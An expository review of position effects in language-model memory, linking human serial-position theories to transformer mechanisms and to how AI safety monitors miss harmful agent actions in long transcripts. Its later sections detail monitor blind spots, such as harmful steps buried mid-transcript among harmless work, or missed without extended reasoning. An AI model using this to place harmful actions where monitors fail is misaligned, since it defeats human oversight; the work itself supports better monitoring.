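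The study tested six open models. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 2 27B have context windows of about 8,000 tokens, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B have 32,000, and Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have 128,000. The inputs filled between 6% and 100% of each window.

The four datasets had 100 short problems each, about comparisons between people, people in rooms, if-then rules and objects moved between boxes. Every problem came with two questions. Given that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie, the retrieval question might be whether Julie is younger than Julian, which the text states. The reasoning question would be whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which the model has to infer. The researchers put the relevant text at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text and measured two differences in accuracy:

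$$\text{primacy} = acc_{first} - acc_{middle} \qquad \text{recency} = acc_{last} - acc_{middle}$$

If primacy and recency are both positive, the lost-in-the-middle effect is their sum. Otherwise, it counts as zero. For GPT-3.5-Turbo in the table above, primacy is 22.0 points and recency is 9.4, so the effect is 31.4.

The dip in accuracy for facts in the middle appeared in all six models as long as the input filled no more than about half the context window. It was largest when the input filled around a quarter of the window for reasoning and somewhat over a third for retrieval. Beyond half, accuracy for facts at the beginning dropped to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy at the end held up. Accuracy was then higher the closer a fact was to the end.

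This would explain the conflict. The early studies used short inputs that left much of the window empty, while InfiniteBench, a 2024 benchmark that found no dip, used inputs of around 100,000 tokens, which fill most of a 128,000-token window. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, a 2026 test on computer code, fits the same pattern. It reports that most of the models it tested favoured the end of the input, especially with programs in COBOL, an old business language. When 128,000 tokens of COBOL filled its window, Llama 3.1 405B answered only 40% of open-ended questions correctly if the relevant information was at the start.

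The fraction of the window can't be the whole explanation, though. Liu and colleagues' 20 passages filled nearly three quarters of the standard GPT-3.5-Turbo's window but less than a fifth of the long-window version's. The two versions' scores differed by at most 0.3 points at any position, although the half-window rule predicts that the standard version would lose its primacy effect. The advertised window may be a proxy for something else, such as the lengths of text that a model mostly saw in training. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) supports this. During extra training on long texts, a model from the Hunyuan family became better at predicting facts hidden in the middle of its input, and the dip shrank considerably.

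These results give mixed support to the human theories. They fit the prediction that lengthening a list lowers recall of the early items but not the last ones. They fit SIMPLE, in which only relative spacing matters, less well. SIMPLE predicts that the first of a series of evenly spaced items should keep some advantage over the middle one, even with the extra competitors that longer filler adds, but the language models lost that advantage. When the window is nearly full, the models retrieve later items better than earlier ones, which is the simple recency that retrieved-context theory predicts without its added primacy term.

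If the pattern extends to current agents, a rule in the opening message has an advantage early in a run and loses it as the window fills. An agent with a one-million-token window would reach the turning point at about 500,000 tokens. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the study, where the largest window was 128,000 tokens.

Veseli and colleagues also found that a fact's position affects how well models retrieve it much more than how well they reason about it. Qwen 2.5 32B answered 82% of the reasoning questions correctly when it had answered the matching retrieval question correctly, and 38% when it had not. When models retrieved the facts successfully, position made little difference to their reasoning, and for some models almost none. A monitor that finds a harmful step in the middle of a transcript may therefore judge that step about as well as it would judge a step at the end.

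### Why needle tests may be too easy

The most common test of long inputs is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides a sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asks the model about it. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) applied versions of this test to 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at eight input lengths and 11 needle positions. Chroma has an interest in showing that long inputs cause trouble, because it sells software that selects relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything, but it did publish its code.

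Position made no notable difference in its basic needle test, but accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question was less similar in meaning to the needle. Accuracy also fell when the input included a sentence that resembled the needle but didn't answer the question, such as a professor's writing advice when the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate. Adding four such sentences lowered accuracy further than adding one, and the drop was larger in longer inputs. GPT models often gave a confident wrong answer in these cases, while Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer.

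Position did affect accuracy on another task. When Chroma asked models to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it, the models were most likely to put the different word in the right place if it came near the beginning. That could be a primacy effect, but the model also has to keep count for longer when the different word comes late.

A flat curve in a needle test may partly reflect how easy the needle is to spot. A sentence of writing advice among research papers stands out like the red word in Rundus's lists. Chroma's evidence that contrast helps models is mixed. In a collection of essays, models found needles on an unrelated topic more reliably than needles that blended in, but in a collection of research papers the topic hardly mattered. Models also did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, even though a stray sentence should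 stand out more in a coherent essay.

Retrieval tests are also easier when the question and the text share wording. NoLiMa is a benchmark designed to remove this overlap. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, but the text states only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Answering requires the knowledge that the museum is in Helsinki, and models' accuracy on such questions drops sharply as the input grows.

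A harmful command in a transcript usually sits among hundreds of similar-looking commands, and it may share no words with an instruction to report anything dangerous. A perfect score on a needle test is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will notice the command.

### Look-alike text in 2026

The best recent results by position come from *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models with inputs of about 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Each model had to solve a school mathematics problem placed either in the middle of other text or at the very end. The study hid the task itself, rather than a fact to be asked about at the end. The test is therefore closer to the situation of an agent with an instruction buried in its context than to that of a monitor looking for evidence.

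When the surrounding text was unrelated news and Wikipedia prose, position mattered little for most of the five models reported. At 8,000 tokens, each model retrieved facts about as well from the middle as from the end. At 64,000 tokens, three models still did. GLM-4.7-FlashX did 14 points worse in the middle, which could be chance, and Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest and oldest of the five, did 30 points worse.

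The results were different when the surrounding text was similar to the problem. The next table shows how many percentage points four newer models gained or lost when the problem moved from the end of a series of other mathematics problems to the middle.

| Model | Solved problems, 8,000 tokens | Solved problems, 64,000 tokens | Unanswered problems, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | +2 | −36 |
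| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −4 | −32 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | +2 | −20 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −32 | −56 |

Three of the four models did well when the problems around the target were already solved, but all four did badly when those problems were unanswered, even in a short input. When the target was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the correct answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. The models could do the mathematics but often solved the wrong problem. Repeating the target problem at the end of an 8,000-token input brought all nine models back to within four points of their normal accuracy.

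Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect confusion between competing questions more than a weakness in the middle. They also never put the problem at the start, so the results fit a general preference for the end as well as a U-shaped curve. With 50 problems per condition, differences of a few points mean little, but the drops among unanswered problems are too large to dismiss. Similar confusion could arise in an agent's transcript, which is full of text that resembles instructions, including old requests, to-do lists and code comments.

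The dip has mostly disappeared in recent models for simple fact-finding, at least when the surrounding text is unrelated. It is harder to tell whether this holds at every position in the longest inputs, because developers now publish few results of this kind. Zhang and colleagues checked the main results tables for the four newer models and found no needle test or other established long-context benchmark. The tables mostly cover coding and agent tasks.

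Million-token context windows are far longer than the contexts in most of these experiments. At such lengths, developers prefer tests that are harder than finding a single planted fact. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes two of them. In MRCR v2, the model reads a conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, and must reproduce one particular reply. In GraphWalks, it must trace connections through a long list of links between nodes.

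Agentpedia, a website about coding agents, gives GraphWalks scores from Anthropic's own documentation. In the harder version, which requires following links outward from a starting node, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with one million. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. A longer list of links also means a larger network to search, as Chroma points out, so length alone may not explain the decline.

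In the easier version, the model only has to find the nodes that link directly to a given node, and Mythos 5 scored 97.5 with one million tokens. This score is an average over positions, but it still limits how large a dip could be. If the links are in random order, a model that missed everything in the middle third of the list could score only about 80. All the links look alike, so similar text around a fact doesn't necessarily stop a strong model from finding it when the question includes the exact string to match.

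## Why position matters inside a language model

Many of the models in these tests did better at some positions than at others, even though the attention formula has no term for a token's age. This is partly due to the transformer's design, which favours certain positions whatever the text is about. The rest comes from training, in which a model learns where useful information tends to be. Either cause can produce a curve like the human one, but the two lead to different predictions about when it will flatten.

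### Causal masking

A transformer is a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head computes its own attention weights and uses them to mix information from other tokens into the current token's representation, the list of numbers that the next layer takes as input.

Nearly all language models use a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Without it, a model in training could look up the next token instead of learning to predict it. The mask gives early tokens an advantage because the earlier a token appears, the more tokens can draw on it.

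Extra layers increase this advantage. Suppose an input has five tokens and every head spreads its weight equally over the tokens available to it. After one layer, the fifth token's representation is an equal mix of all five. The second layer mixes the five equally again, but by then each later token's representation already includes parts of the tokens before it, so the first token is counted several times. The table shows what each token contributes to the fifth token's representation.

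| | First token | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Two layers | 46% | 26% | 16% | 9% | 4% |
| Three layers | 67% | 21% | 8% | 3% | 1% |
| Three layers, each keeping half of the old representation | 33% | 20% | 14% | 11% | 22% |

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that in a network with only attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. A sliding-window mask, which lets a token draw only on a fixed number of preceding tokens, slows this but doesn't prevent it. They also trained small networks to report the label of one item out of eight, with the answer equally likely to be at any position. The networks favoured early items, and the preference grew with the number of layers.

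Large language models have many layers and still use far more than their first token, so something must counteract the mask. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) add the residual connection to the analysis in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. This standard component adds the output of the heads to a token's old representation. They find that the mask, residual connections and position encodings together often produce a U-shaped pattern of influence.

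The last row of the table shows how that can happen. When each layer keeps half of the old representation, the fifth token retains much of its own content, and the contributions are high at both ends. This toy network is untrained and its tokens have no meaning, so a U-shaped curve is weak evidence that a model's retrieval works like human memory. But the recency effect here covers only one token, so it can't explain why a model would favour the last few thousand tokens of a transcript.

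### Position encodings

Position encodings can widen that stretch. They give the model information about where tokens are, which the mask conveys only indirectly. The simplest kind, a decay mask, subtracts a fixed amount *m* from a token's score for each step of distance. If *m* is 0.1, a token gets about 37% of the weight of an equally relevant token ten places nearer.

Within a single layer, the nearest tokens have the advantage. Over many layers, the causal mask pulls the other way. Wu and colleagues worked out roughly how far back the most influential token is:

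$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^{m} - 1}$$

Here *t* is the number of layers. With 32 layers and an *m* of 0.1, the peak is about 300 tokens back. The first token would then have the most influence in a 200-token input, but would be far beyond the peak in a 3,000-token input. This could partly explain why Veseli and colleagues found that facts at the beginning lost their advantage in longer inputs. It can't fully explain this, because the formula depends on distance in tokens, while their result depends on how full the window is. The formula also leaves out residual connections, so it gives the direction of the effect but doesn't predict how any real model will behave.

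The Llama models and many others use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It groups the numbers used to compute an attention score into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score then depends on the angle between two tokens' arrows, and so on the distance between the tokens. If the arrows pointed the same way before being turned, a distance of *x* tokens multiplies their score by cos(*xθ*), where *θ* is the turn per token. Pairs turn at different speeds, and models seem to rely mostly on the slow ones. At a typical slow speed of 1/10,000 of a radian per token, the score keeps 99.5% of its value at 1,000 tokens and 54% at 10,000.

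RoPE therefore favours recent tokens much less strongly than a decay mask does. At that speed, the proof by Wu and colleagues covers inputs of up to about 31,000 tokens, which is a small part of a long transcript.

In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained five versions of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 design with 124 million parameters, varying the strength of the position encoding from zero to double its normal value. In the attention heads they examined, the preference for recent tokens was absent at zero and strongest at double strength. All five versions predicted text almost equally well, so at least in this model, the strength of the preference was partly a side effect of the design.

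### Attention sinks

The first token of an input often receives very large attention weights even when it carries little meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A common explanation is that an attention head's weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is always available.

Wu and colleagues' theory connects sinks to the mask and fits two earlier findings. With a sliding-window mask, the sink stays on the first token of the whole input instead of moving to the first token of each window. With a mask that lets every token attend to an opening block, all the tokens in the block become sinks. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) also relates sinks to the bias the mask creates, and describes practical remedies for such problems as an open question.

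Attention sinks make attention weights harder to interpret. A sink gets its very large weight because of its position, and a rule in the opening message of a transcript is close to these sinks. Large weights at the start are therefore poor evidence that the model is using the rule.

In some tasks, attention weights do match performance. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) used a retrieval task with 50 key-value pairs and found that attention weights varied with position in much the same way as accuracy. It traced part of the bias to particular numbers in the tokens' representations that rise or fall steadily with position. Earlier layers pass this position information to later layers, which use it, so the bias isn't only in the scores that one attention head computes.

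### What training asks a model to retrieve

Training can produce a U-shaped curve too. When Wu and colleagues trained small networks on sequences whose answer was always the first or last item, the networks with position encodings did worst when the answer was in the middle. This is unsurprising, since no training answer had been there. The dip did not appear when the answers were spread evenly, or with the other uneven patterns they tried.

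In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested whether a less obvious demand could have the same effect. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from random starting weights, using only memory tasks with lists of 64 random nouns. Each model went through 100,000 lists 25 times.

One task was free recall of the whole list. In the other, running span, the model had to produce only the last one to seven items, with the number chosen at random. It needed the last item in every trial, the one before it in six trials out of seven, the seventh from the end in one out of seven, and nothing earlier. A third group of models learned both tasks together.

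| Training task | GPT-2 models | Llama 3.2 1B | After disruption of attention sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list | Near-perfect recall, starting with the first items | The same | Worse recall, above all of the first item |
| Last one to seven items | Recency | Recency | No significant change |
| Both | U-shaped curve | Near-perfect recall, starting from either end | GPT-2 models lose the U-shape and recall less of the whole list; Llama recalls fewer early items |

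On the whole-list task, the models recalled so much that there was little room for a primacy effect in accuracy. The effect appeared in the order of recall, as the models started with the first item and worked forward. They didn't copy this order from training examples, because the researchers had shuffled the answers. Zhang, Griffiths and Norman had calculated that recalling items in this order would also retrieve the most items in human free recall.

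The recency in the running-span task only reflects what the task required. The combined task is more informative because the GPT-2 models recalled the last items better even when they had to produce the whole list, which requires every item equally. This supports the rational account's idea that a system that often needs recent items will favour them in general. But in the combined task, the models had to recall the last few items before the whole list. Their output therefore already repeated those items when they began the full recall, which may have caused some of the recency.

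Salvatore and colleagues also tried a task closer to ordinary language modelling. The models saw a list of symbols, then saw part of it again and had to fill in the symbols that came next. When some questions could come from anywhere in the list and others mostly from the end, the GPT-2 models again had a U-shaped curve and Llama had a much shallower one.

The study assumed that ordinary training text makes similar demands but did not measure this, which is the remaining gap in the argument. Anderson and Schooler's findings on everyday language make the assumption plausible. The Hunyuan model's dip also shrank during extra training on long texts, as expected if the dip depends on what training requires. Of the explanations developed for humans, this account of recency applies best to language models.

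### Primacy without rehearsal

Primacy is harder to explain as an adaptation, since free recall requires the first item no more often than any other. Salvatore and colleagues suspected that the causal mask produces primacy, so they trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and keeps a running summary, showed strong primacy. T5, a transformer that reads its input without a causal mask, had a flat curve and was equally likely to begin recall at any position. Reading in one direction therefore seems necessary for primacy, although T5 differs from the other models in more than its mask.

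The researchers then disrupted attention sinks by interfering with every layer in which a head gave the first token an average weight above 0.8. This affected whole layers, not just the sinks, but the model could still do the running-span task, so general damage isn't an obvious explanation for the loss of primacy. However, running span is also the easier task, which weakens the comparison.

In a further test on GPT-2 Small, disrupting the attention weights at the first token harmed recall of the entire list, while disrupting them at other positions harmed recall only of nearby items. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the sink helps the model retrieve information from anywhere in the input, not just the beginning.

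Rehearsal explains much of human primacy, but a transformer with a causal mask has no close equivalent. Later text can't strengthen an earlier token, because it never changes that token's representation. Early content does spread into the representations of later tokens, which is a loose parallel, but this happens automatically and in proportion to the attention weights, whereas people choose what to rehearse and need time to do it.

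Preventing rehearsal or changing the pace of presentation can adjust the serial position curve in people, but neither has a counterpart in a monitor that reads a transcript once. On the evidence here, the monitor's primacy effect should depend on the number of layers, the attention mask, attention sinks and the position encoding, none of which a user can change.

### Induction heads and the neighbour effect

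Retrieved-context theory predicts that recalling one item brings back its neighbours, especially the next one. Transformers do something similar by means of induction heads. If the text contains "light cat table water" and later "cat" again, an induction head finds the earlier "cat" and makes "table" a more likely continuation. It works together with another head in an earlier layer. In one version of the circuit, the process has two steps:

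1. The earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and retrieves its position.
2. The induction head looks for the token just after that position and raises its probability.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) showed that the equations of the context maintenance and retrieval model, a leading version of retrieved-context theory, can take almost the same form as the transformer's. In the memory model, the context that a word brings back plays the role that position plays in the transformer. But the memory model updates its context one word at a time, while a transformer can process all positions at once.

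The researchers then tested the match on 12 trained models, including GPT-2, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. Each model read a random series of tokens twice. The researchers averaged each head's attention scores by distance from the earlier copy of the current token, and adjusted four settings of the memory model to fit the resulting curve. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the average squared error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of settings. For the strongest 200, the errors were 0.12 and 0.97. The fitted rates of context drift were in a similar range to those from human recall.

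This is a good fit, but a bell curve is easy to outperform when the data have a sharp peak on one token. The memory model is also flexible enough to fit some heads that favour the repeated token itself, which are not induction heads by the usual definition. The fit concerns only the neighbours of a repeated token and doesn't show that context drift causes recency in a transformer. Ji-An and colleagues mention a link to the lost-in-the-middle effect only as a possibility.

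Removing heads gives stronger evidence about what they do. Ji-An and colleagues measured how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how much it gained from the context in between. In most of the models they tested, removing the 10% of heads that best fitted the memory model reduced this gain more than removing the same number of heads at random. They point out that other heads can partly compensate for a missing one, and that the removed heads may have mattered for reasons unrelated to their resemblance to memory.

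The neighbour effect develops during training. Mistry and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, the probability of the token after the repeated one rose about tenfold, mostly after the first thousand training steps. Removing the induction heads, which make up about 5% of all heads, eliminated the effect. Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers reduced it much less.

People favour neighbours on both sides, but the effect in transformers is far narrower. In most of these heads, the scores fell off within two to four tokens after the match, with no gradual decline before it.

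Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, found the same narrow pattern in larger models with seven to nine billion parameters. They presented 500 random words and then repeated one from the middle. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma gave the highest probability to the word that had originally followed the repeated word, with no comparable rise for the word before it. Llama's response was nearly flat.

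The Llama and Qwen models also repeated lists of 14 letters after seeing worked examples. With all its attention heads intact, the instruction-tuned Llama moved correctly from one letter to the next 98% of the time. This fell to 28% without its 50 strongest induction heads, and to 90% without 50 other heads. Qwen scored 97% when intact, 0% without its 50 strongest induction heads, and 100% without 50 others. With 100 heads removed, Qwen mostly failed regardless of which heads they were, so the difference is informative only when fewer heads are removed.

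The neighbour effect is the clearest case of a human memory pattern that a known circuit produces in transformers. It is less useful for predicting what a monitor will miss. The effect spans only two to four tokens, and a typical agent step is much longer, so it doesn't reach the next tool call. A monitor that finds a suspicious command could still connect it to the next step, but these experiments give no reason to expect that to be easier than connecting it to the previous one.

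### Competition between earlier and later values

A transcript often contains several values for the same thing. For example, a test fails, then passes, then fails again, or a user changes the name of the folder that the agent is allowed to edit. Human memory theories predict interference here, because one cue matches several stored items.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) built a simple version of this problem. They repeated the same token up to 40 times, each time followed by different random tokens, and then placed it once more at the end. They measured which of the earlier followers the model assigned the highest probability of coming next, and averaged the results over thousands of random sequences to cancel out the effects of word meaning.

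The favoured position depended on the model. Mistral favoured the latest followers, and Falcon-Mamba, which isn't a transformer, favoured the earliest. Gemma favoured the middle when there were few repetitions and the end when there were many. If the same happens with meaningful text, a monitor built on one model might rely on the latest status of a test while a monitor built on another model relied on an outdated one.

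A second experiment gave the models a cue that identified the correct target. Five short episodes, about 200 random tokens apart, each contained a unique token, then a token common to all five, then a unique target. The input ended with the first two tokens of one episode, and the model had to predict that episode's target. The four transformers usually ranked the correct target highest, but they also gave raised probabilities to the other episodes' targets, which is the sign of interference.

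In their summary, the researchers say retrieval was weakest for episodes in the middle. Their more detailed description suggests that Llama, Mistral and Qwen instead did best on episodes near the end and worse on earlier ones. The probabilities were also low. Llama assigned even the correct target a probability well under 1%, perhaps because a string of random tokens contains no cue to retrieve anything.

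Removing the strongest induction heads often made the correct target stand out less from its competitors. These heads therefore seem to help a model keep similar episodes apart, which people do using context, according to retrieved-context theory. This may be relevant to the tests by Zhang and colleagues, in which models often solved the wrong mathematics problem, but nobody has yet checked whether induction heads are involved in those errors.

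### Models that cannot look back

A state-space model compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size state, which it updates with each token. Unlike a transformer, it can't look up an earlier token, so it can lose information much as a person does. If position effects came only from attention weights, state-space models should not have them.

Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, trained a structured state-space model to read lists of 64, 128 or 256 random numbers and then judge whether further numbers had been on the list. The model showed a primacy effect, with the highest accuracy on the first items, but no recency effect. The last items were the hardest when the question came immediately after the list. The training questions covered all positions equally, so the preference for early items did not come from the data.

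This result makes the source of primacy less clear. An older type of recurrent network also reads in one direction, yet it was equally accurate at all positions on Morita's task. Salvatore and colleagues' recurrent network, however, showed strong primacy in free recall. Reading in one direction may be necessary for primacy, but it isn't sufficient. The kind of test also seems to matter, as it did for Poltrock and MacLeod's students.

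Morita also notes that these models have no mechanism like rehearsal. Their primacy effect is therefore another case where the curve resembles the human one but has a different cause.

Bajaj and colleagues' experiments with repeated tokens included two state-space models, Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, and RecurrentGemma, which combines a recurrent design with attention over nearby text. All three tended to predict the token that had followed the repeated one, although they favoured different positions. In Falcon-Mamba, removing the 5% of internal channels that contributed most to this tendency reduced it by 93%, compared with 11% for random channels. The figures were 98% and 6% for Mamba, and 68% and 43% for RecurrentGemma. Removing 1% of channels gave inconsistent results. RecurrentGemma's curve was U-shaped, but because the model also uses attention, the shape can't be attributed to recurrence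 alone.

### From small models to current ones

The most controlled experiments used the smallest models. Salvatore and colleagues could choose exactly what their models had to retrieve, but those models had never been trained on sentences, and the lists had 64 items. A transcript of 500,000 tokens is thousands of times longer and consists of meaningful text.

The trend with size is another reason not to extrapolate directly from these small models to frontier models. Llama 3.2 1B, itself tiny by current standards, had almost no dip where the GPT-2 models had a clear one. Morita left transformers out of the main comparison because they scored perfectly on even the hardest lists the available computers could handle. In both studies, position affected accuracy only when the task was hard enough for the model to make mistakes. Tests on larger models fit this pattern, since recent models find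 a planted fact almost anywhere in unrelated text but fail on a problem buried among similar unanswered ones. A frontier model's accuracy may therefore be even across an easy transcript but vary with position in a difficult one of the same length.

Some of the causes are more likely than others to carry over to other models. The effect of the causal mask follows from arithmetic and applies to any transformer that uses one, whatever its size, although training can offset it. The effect of training demands depends on the training data, and developers of frontier models publish little about theirs. Even models of similar size differ. Among the four families that Bajaj and colleagues tested, instruction tuning changed Mistral from repeating the current word to predicting the next one, but hardly changed Qwen.

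The two kinds of cause also suggest different remedies. If a monitor's weak spot comes mainly from what it learned to retrieve, training it on transcripts with harmful actions spread evenly across positions should flatten the curve. If it comes mainly from the mask and the position encoding, this training would have to counteract the design and might leave a dip in detection on the longest inputs. To distinguish these causes, an experiment could train two copies of the same model on equal numbers of transcripts, one with the harmful actions spread evenly and the other with most of them near the end, and compare their detection rates at each position.

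## What model monitors miss in long transcripts

A monitor has to read a transcript and decide whether anything in it is harmful, which is a vaguer task than retrieving a fact or repeating a list. The most direct evidence on how length and position affect this task comes from Martin and Roger's *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all frontier models at the time.

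### Harmless work around a harmful action

Martin and Roger made long transcripts by joining short ones. They combined clean transcripts of real coding work with agent runs from a collection called MonitorBench, each of which contained a harmful action. They put the clean work either entirely before the MonitorBench run or on both sides of it. The harmful run stayed the same, so any change in the detection rate had to come from the added text. In a separate test, they put a single, more obvious harmful action at different points in a clean transcript.

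The monitor read a description of the behaviour to flag, then the transcript, then some guidance on judging it. It had to begin its response with a verdict of true or false. Martin and Roger adjusted the wording for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. They didn't measure false alarms more precisely than that, so their results are better for comparing one model at different lengths than for ranking the three models.

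A detection rate means little without a limit on false alarms. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) gave a small model only the user's request and the agent's final reply, and asked it to judge runs whose faults had not changed the reply. The model flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault. But its input was the same for the clean version of each run, so it flagged clean runs just as often and had not detected any of the faults. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on matching clean runs from the detection rate.

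Martin and Roger's monitors missed harmful actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless work as they did in the original transcripts. The practical effect depends on the original miss rate. A thirtyfold increase would turn a miss rate of 1% into 30%, while a doubling would turn 20% into 40%. Every model missed some actions at this length, and none caught all of the more obvious ones in long transcripts either.

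The obvious actions were hardest to detect in the middle of the transcript. This effect was stronger without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out its thinking before it answers. With 500,000 tokens of harmless work before the MonitorBench run and 100,000 after it, a monitor without extended reasoning detected only 5% of the harmful actions. If it also flagged up to 2% of clean transcripts, it did little better than flagging at random. The detection rate of Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also fell, but much less.

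More reasoning usually helped, but raising the reasoning budget is not a dependable fix. GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger budget when the harmless work came first, and Opus 4.6 didn't use the extra budget it had.

### Comparison with the human predictions

All four human theories predict the dip in the middle. The 5% result also fits the prediction that filler after the end removes the recency effect. The harmful run came well past the midpoint of that transcript, but another 100,000 tokens of work followed it. Monitors could identify the obvious actions when the transcript stopped right after them, so the later text seems to matter.

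The same result is hard to reconcile with Veseli and colleagues' finding that later facts are easier to retrieve once the input fills more than half of the context window. If the monitor's window was about a million tokens, an input of more than 600,000 tokens would have filled more than half of it, and a late action should have been relatively easy to find. The finding may apply to retrieving a fact on request but not to noticing harm.

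Monitors missed more when all the harmless work came before the MonitorBench run, even though that run was still the last thing they read. This looks like a clearer mismatch with human memory, because lengthening a word list hardly affects people's recall of the last few words.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because the MonitorBench run is itself long. A harmful action in it may come dozens of steps before the end, far outside the eight or so items that benefit from recency in people. Suppose 900 harmless steps are added before a run of 100 evenly spaced steps. In SIMPLE, the temporal distinctiveness model, with *c* at 2, this lowers the distinctiveness of the last step by less than 1%, but that of a step halfway through the original run by about 35%. A human theory can therefore predict a substantial loss for an action near the end of a transcript, provided it isn't among the very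 last steps. A proper test of recency would have to put the harmful action in the final step and vary only the amount of text before it.

### Finding a fact and noticing harm

Recent models do well on needle tests, which specify exactly what to find. They still miss harmful actions when monitoring because their instructions name only broad categories, such as sabotage or deception.

The causal mask also makes this harder, because a model can't use later steps when it processes a command. If only a later step reveals that the command was harmful, the model has to connect the two when it processes that step or when it gives its verdict.

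In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) measured how much it helps monitors to name what they should check. Monitors read short exchanges in which an assistant was supposed to give a customer a value from their own record, such as a delivery address, but sometimes gave one from another customer's record. The easiest errors to spot were values of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program that checked whether the value could belong in that field caught all of these.

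Nine language models averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy on these cases, where guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean exchanges approved. Xu added a rule requiring the monitor to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. For the seven models tested with and without the rule, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The exchanges were two lines long, so neither length nor position could have caused the original failures.

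Even detailed instructions don't guarantee detection. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash received full transcripts with every tool call, along with the source code of the program that graded the runs. It still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the grading system had found, and sometimes explained away the agent's behaviour. It missed the same 12 when it was also given the server's logs. The grading system caught them by applying fixed rules to the tool calls. Twenty-seven cases are too few for a precise miss rate, but they suggest that developers should use ordinary code to check any rule they can state exactly.

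Extended reasoning may help because it lets a monitor re-examine the transcript. Martin and Roger required the verdict at the start of the response, so a model without extended reasoning had to decide right after reading the transcript. A model that reasons first can write down a suspicious step and compare it with other passages. Its notes then supply some of the wording that the original instructions lacked. This explanation fits the results, but Martin and Roger didn't test it.

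Length can also hurt detection without any loss of memory. Suppose a monitor gives every step a suspicion score and flags a transcript if any score passes a threshold. Scores for harmless steps follow a bell curve, and the score for a harmful step has the same spread but an average four standard deviations higher. A longer transcript has more chances for a false alarm, so the threshold must be higher to flag only 2% of clean transcripts. It must be about 3.5 standard deviations above the harmless average for 100 steps and 4.1 for 1,000, which lowers the detection rate from 68% to 46%.

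A real monitor may not work this way, and the calculation can't explain a dip in the middle, since it treats every position alike. But it shows that a falling detection rate doesn't prove forgetting. Monitors can also err toward false alarms. *Paranoid Monitors* reports that in transcripts longer than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors rated harmless runs as more suspicious on average than harmful ones.

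### Failures that do not depend on length

A transcript sometimes doesn't contain the evidence a monitor needs. If an assistant gives a plausible delivery address, the monitor can't tell whether it belongs to this customer or another one. Xu expresses the limit as a formula:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,TV$$

Here *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how far apart clean and harmful transcripts are. It is 0 when they look identical and 1 when no transcript could be both. If 40% of leaks involve a value of the wrong kind and the rest are indistinguishable from clean exchanges, *TV* is 0.4 and no monitor can score above 70%.

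Xu then tested the effect of length using agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, with the customer's data always in the middle. When clean and leaking sessions looked alike, the monitors' average score stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. Their performance was already at chance on the shortest sessions, so extra text couldn't lower it further.

The results changed when Xu supplied the missing evidence. Monitors now saw a second run of the same request, made while the system held different data from another customer, and a rule for comparing the two runs. If the answer changed, it must have depended on the other customer's data. As the sessions grew from 2 turns to 64, five of the seven models stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The other two, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen 2.5 72B, lost up to 39 points, falling from nearly perfect on short sessions to barely better than chance on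 long ones.

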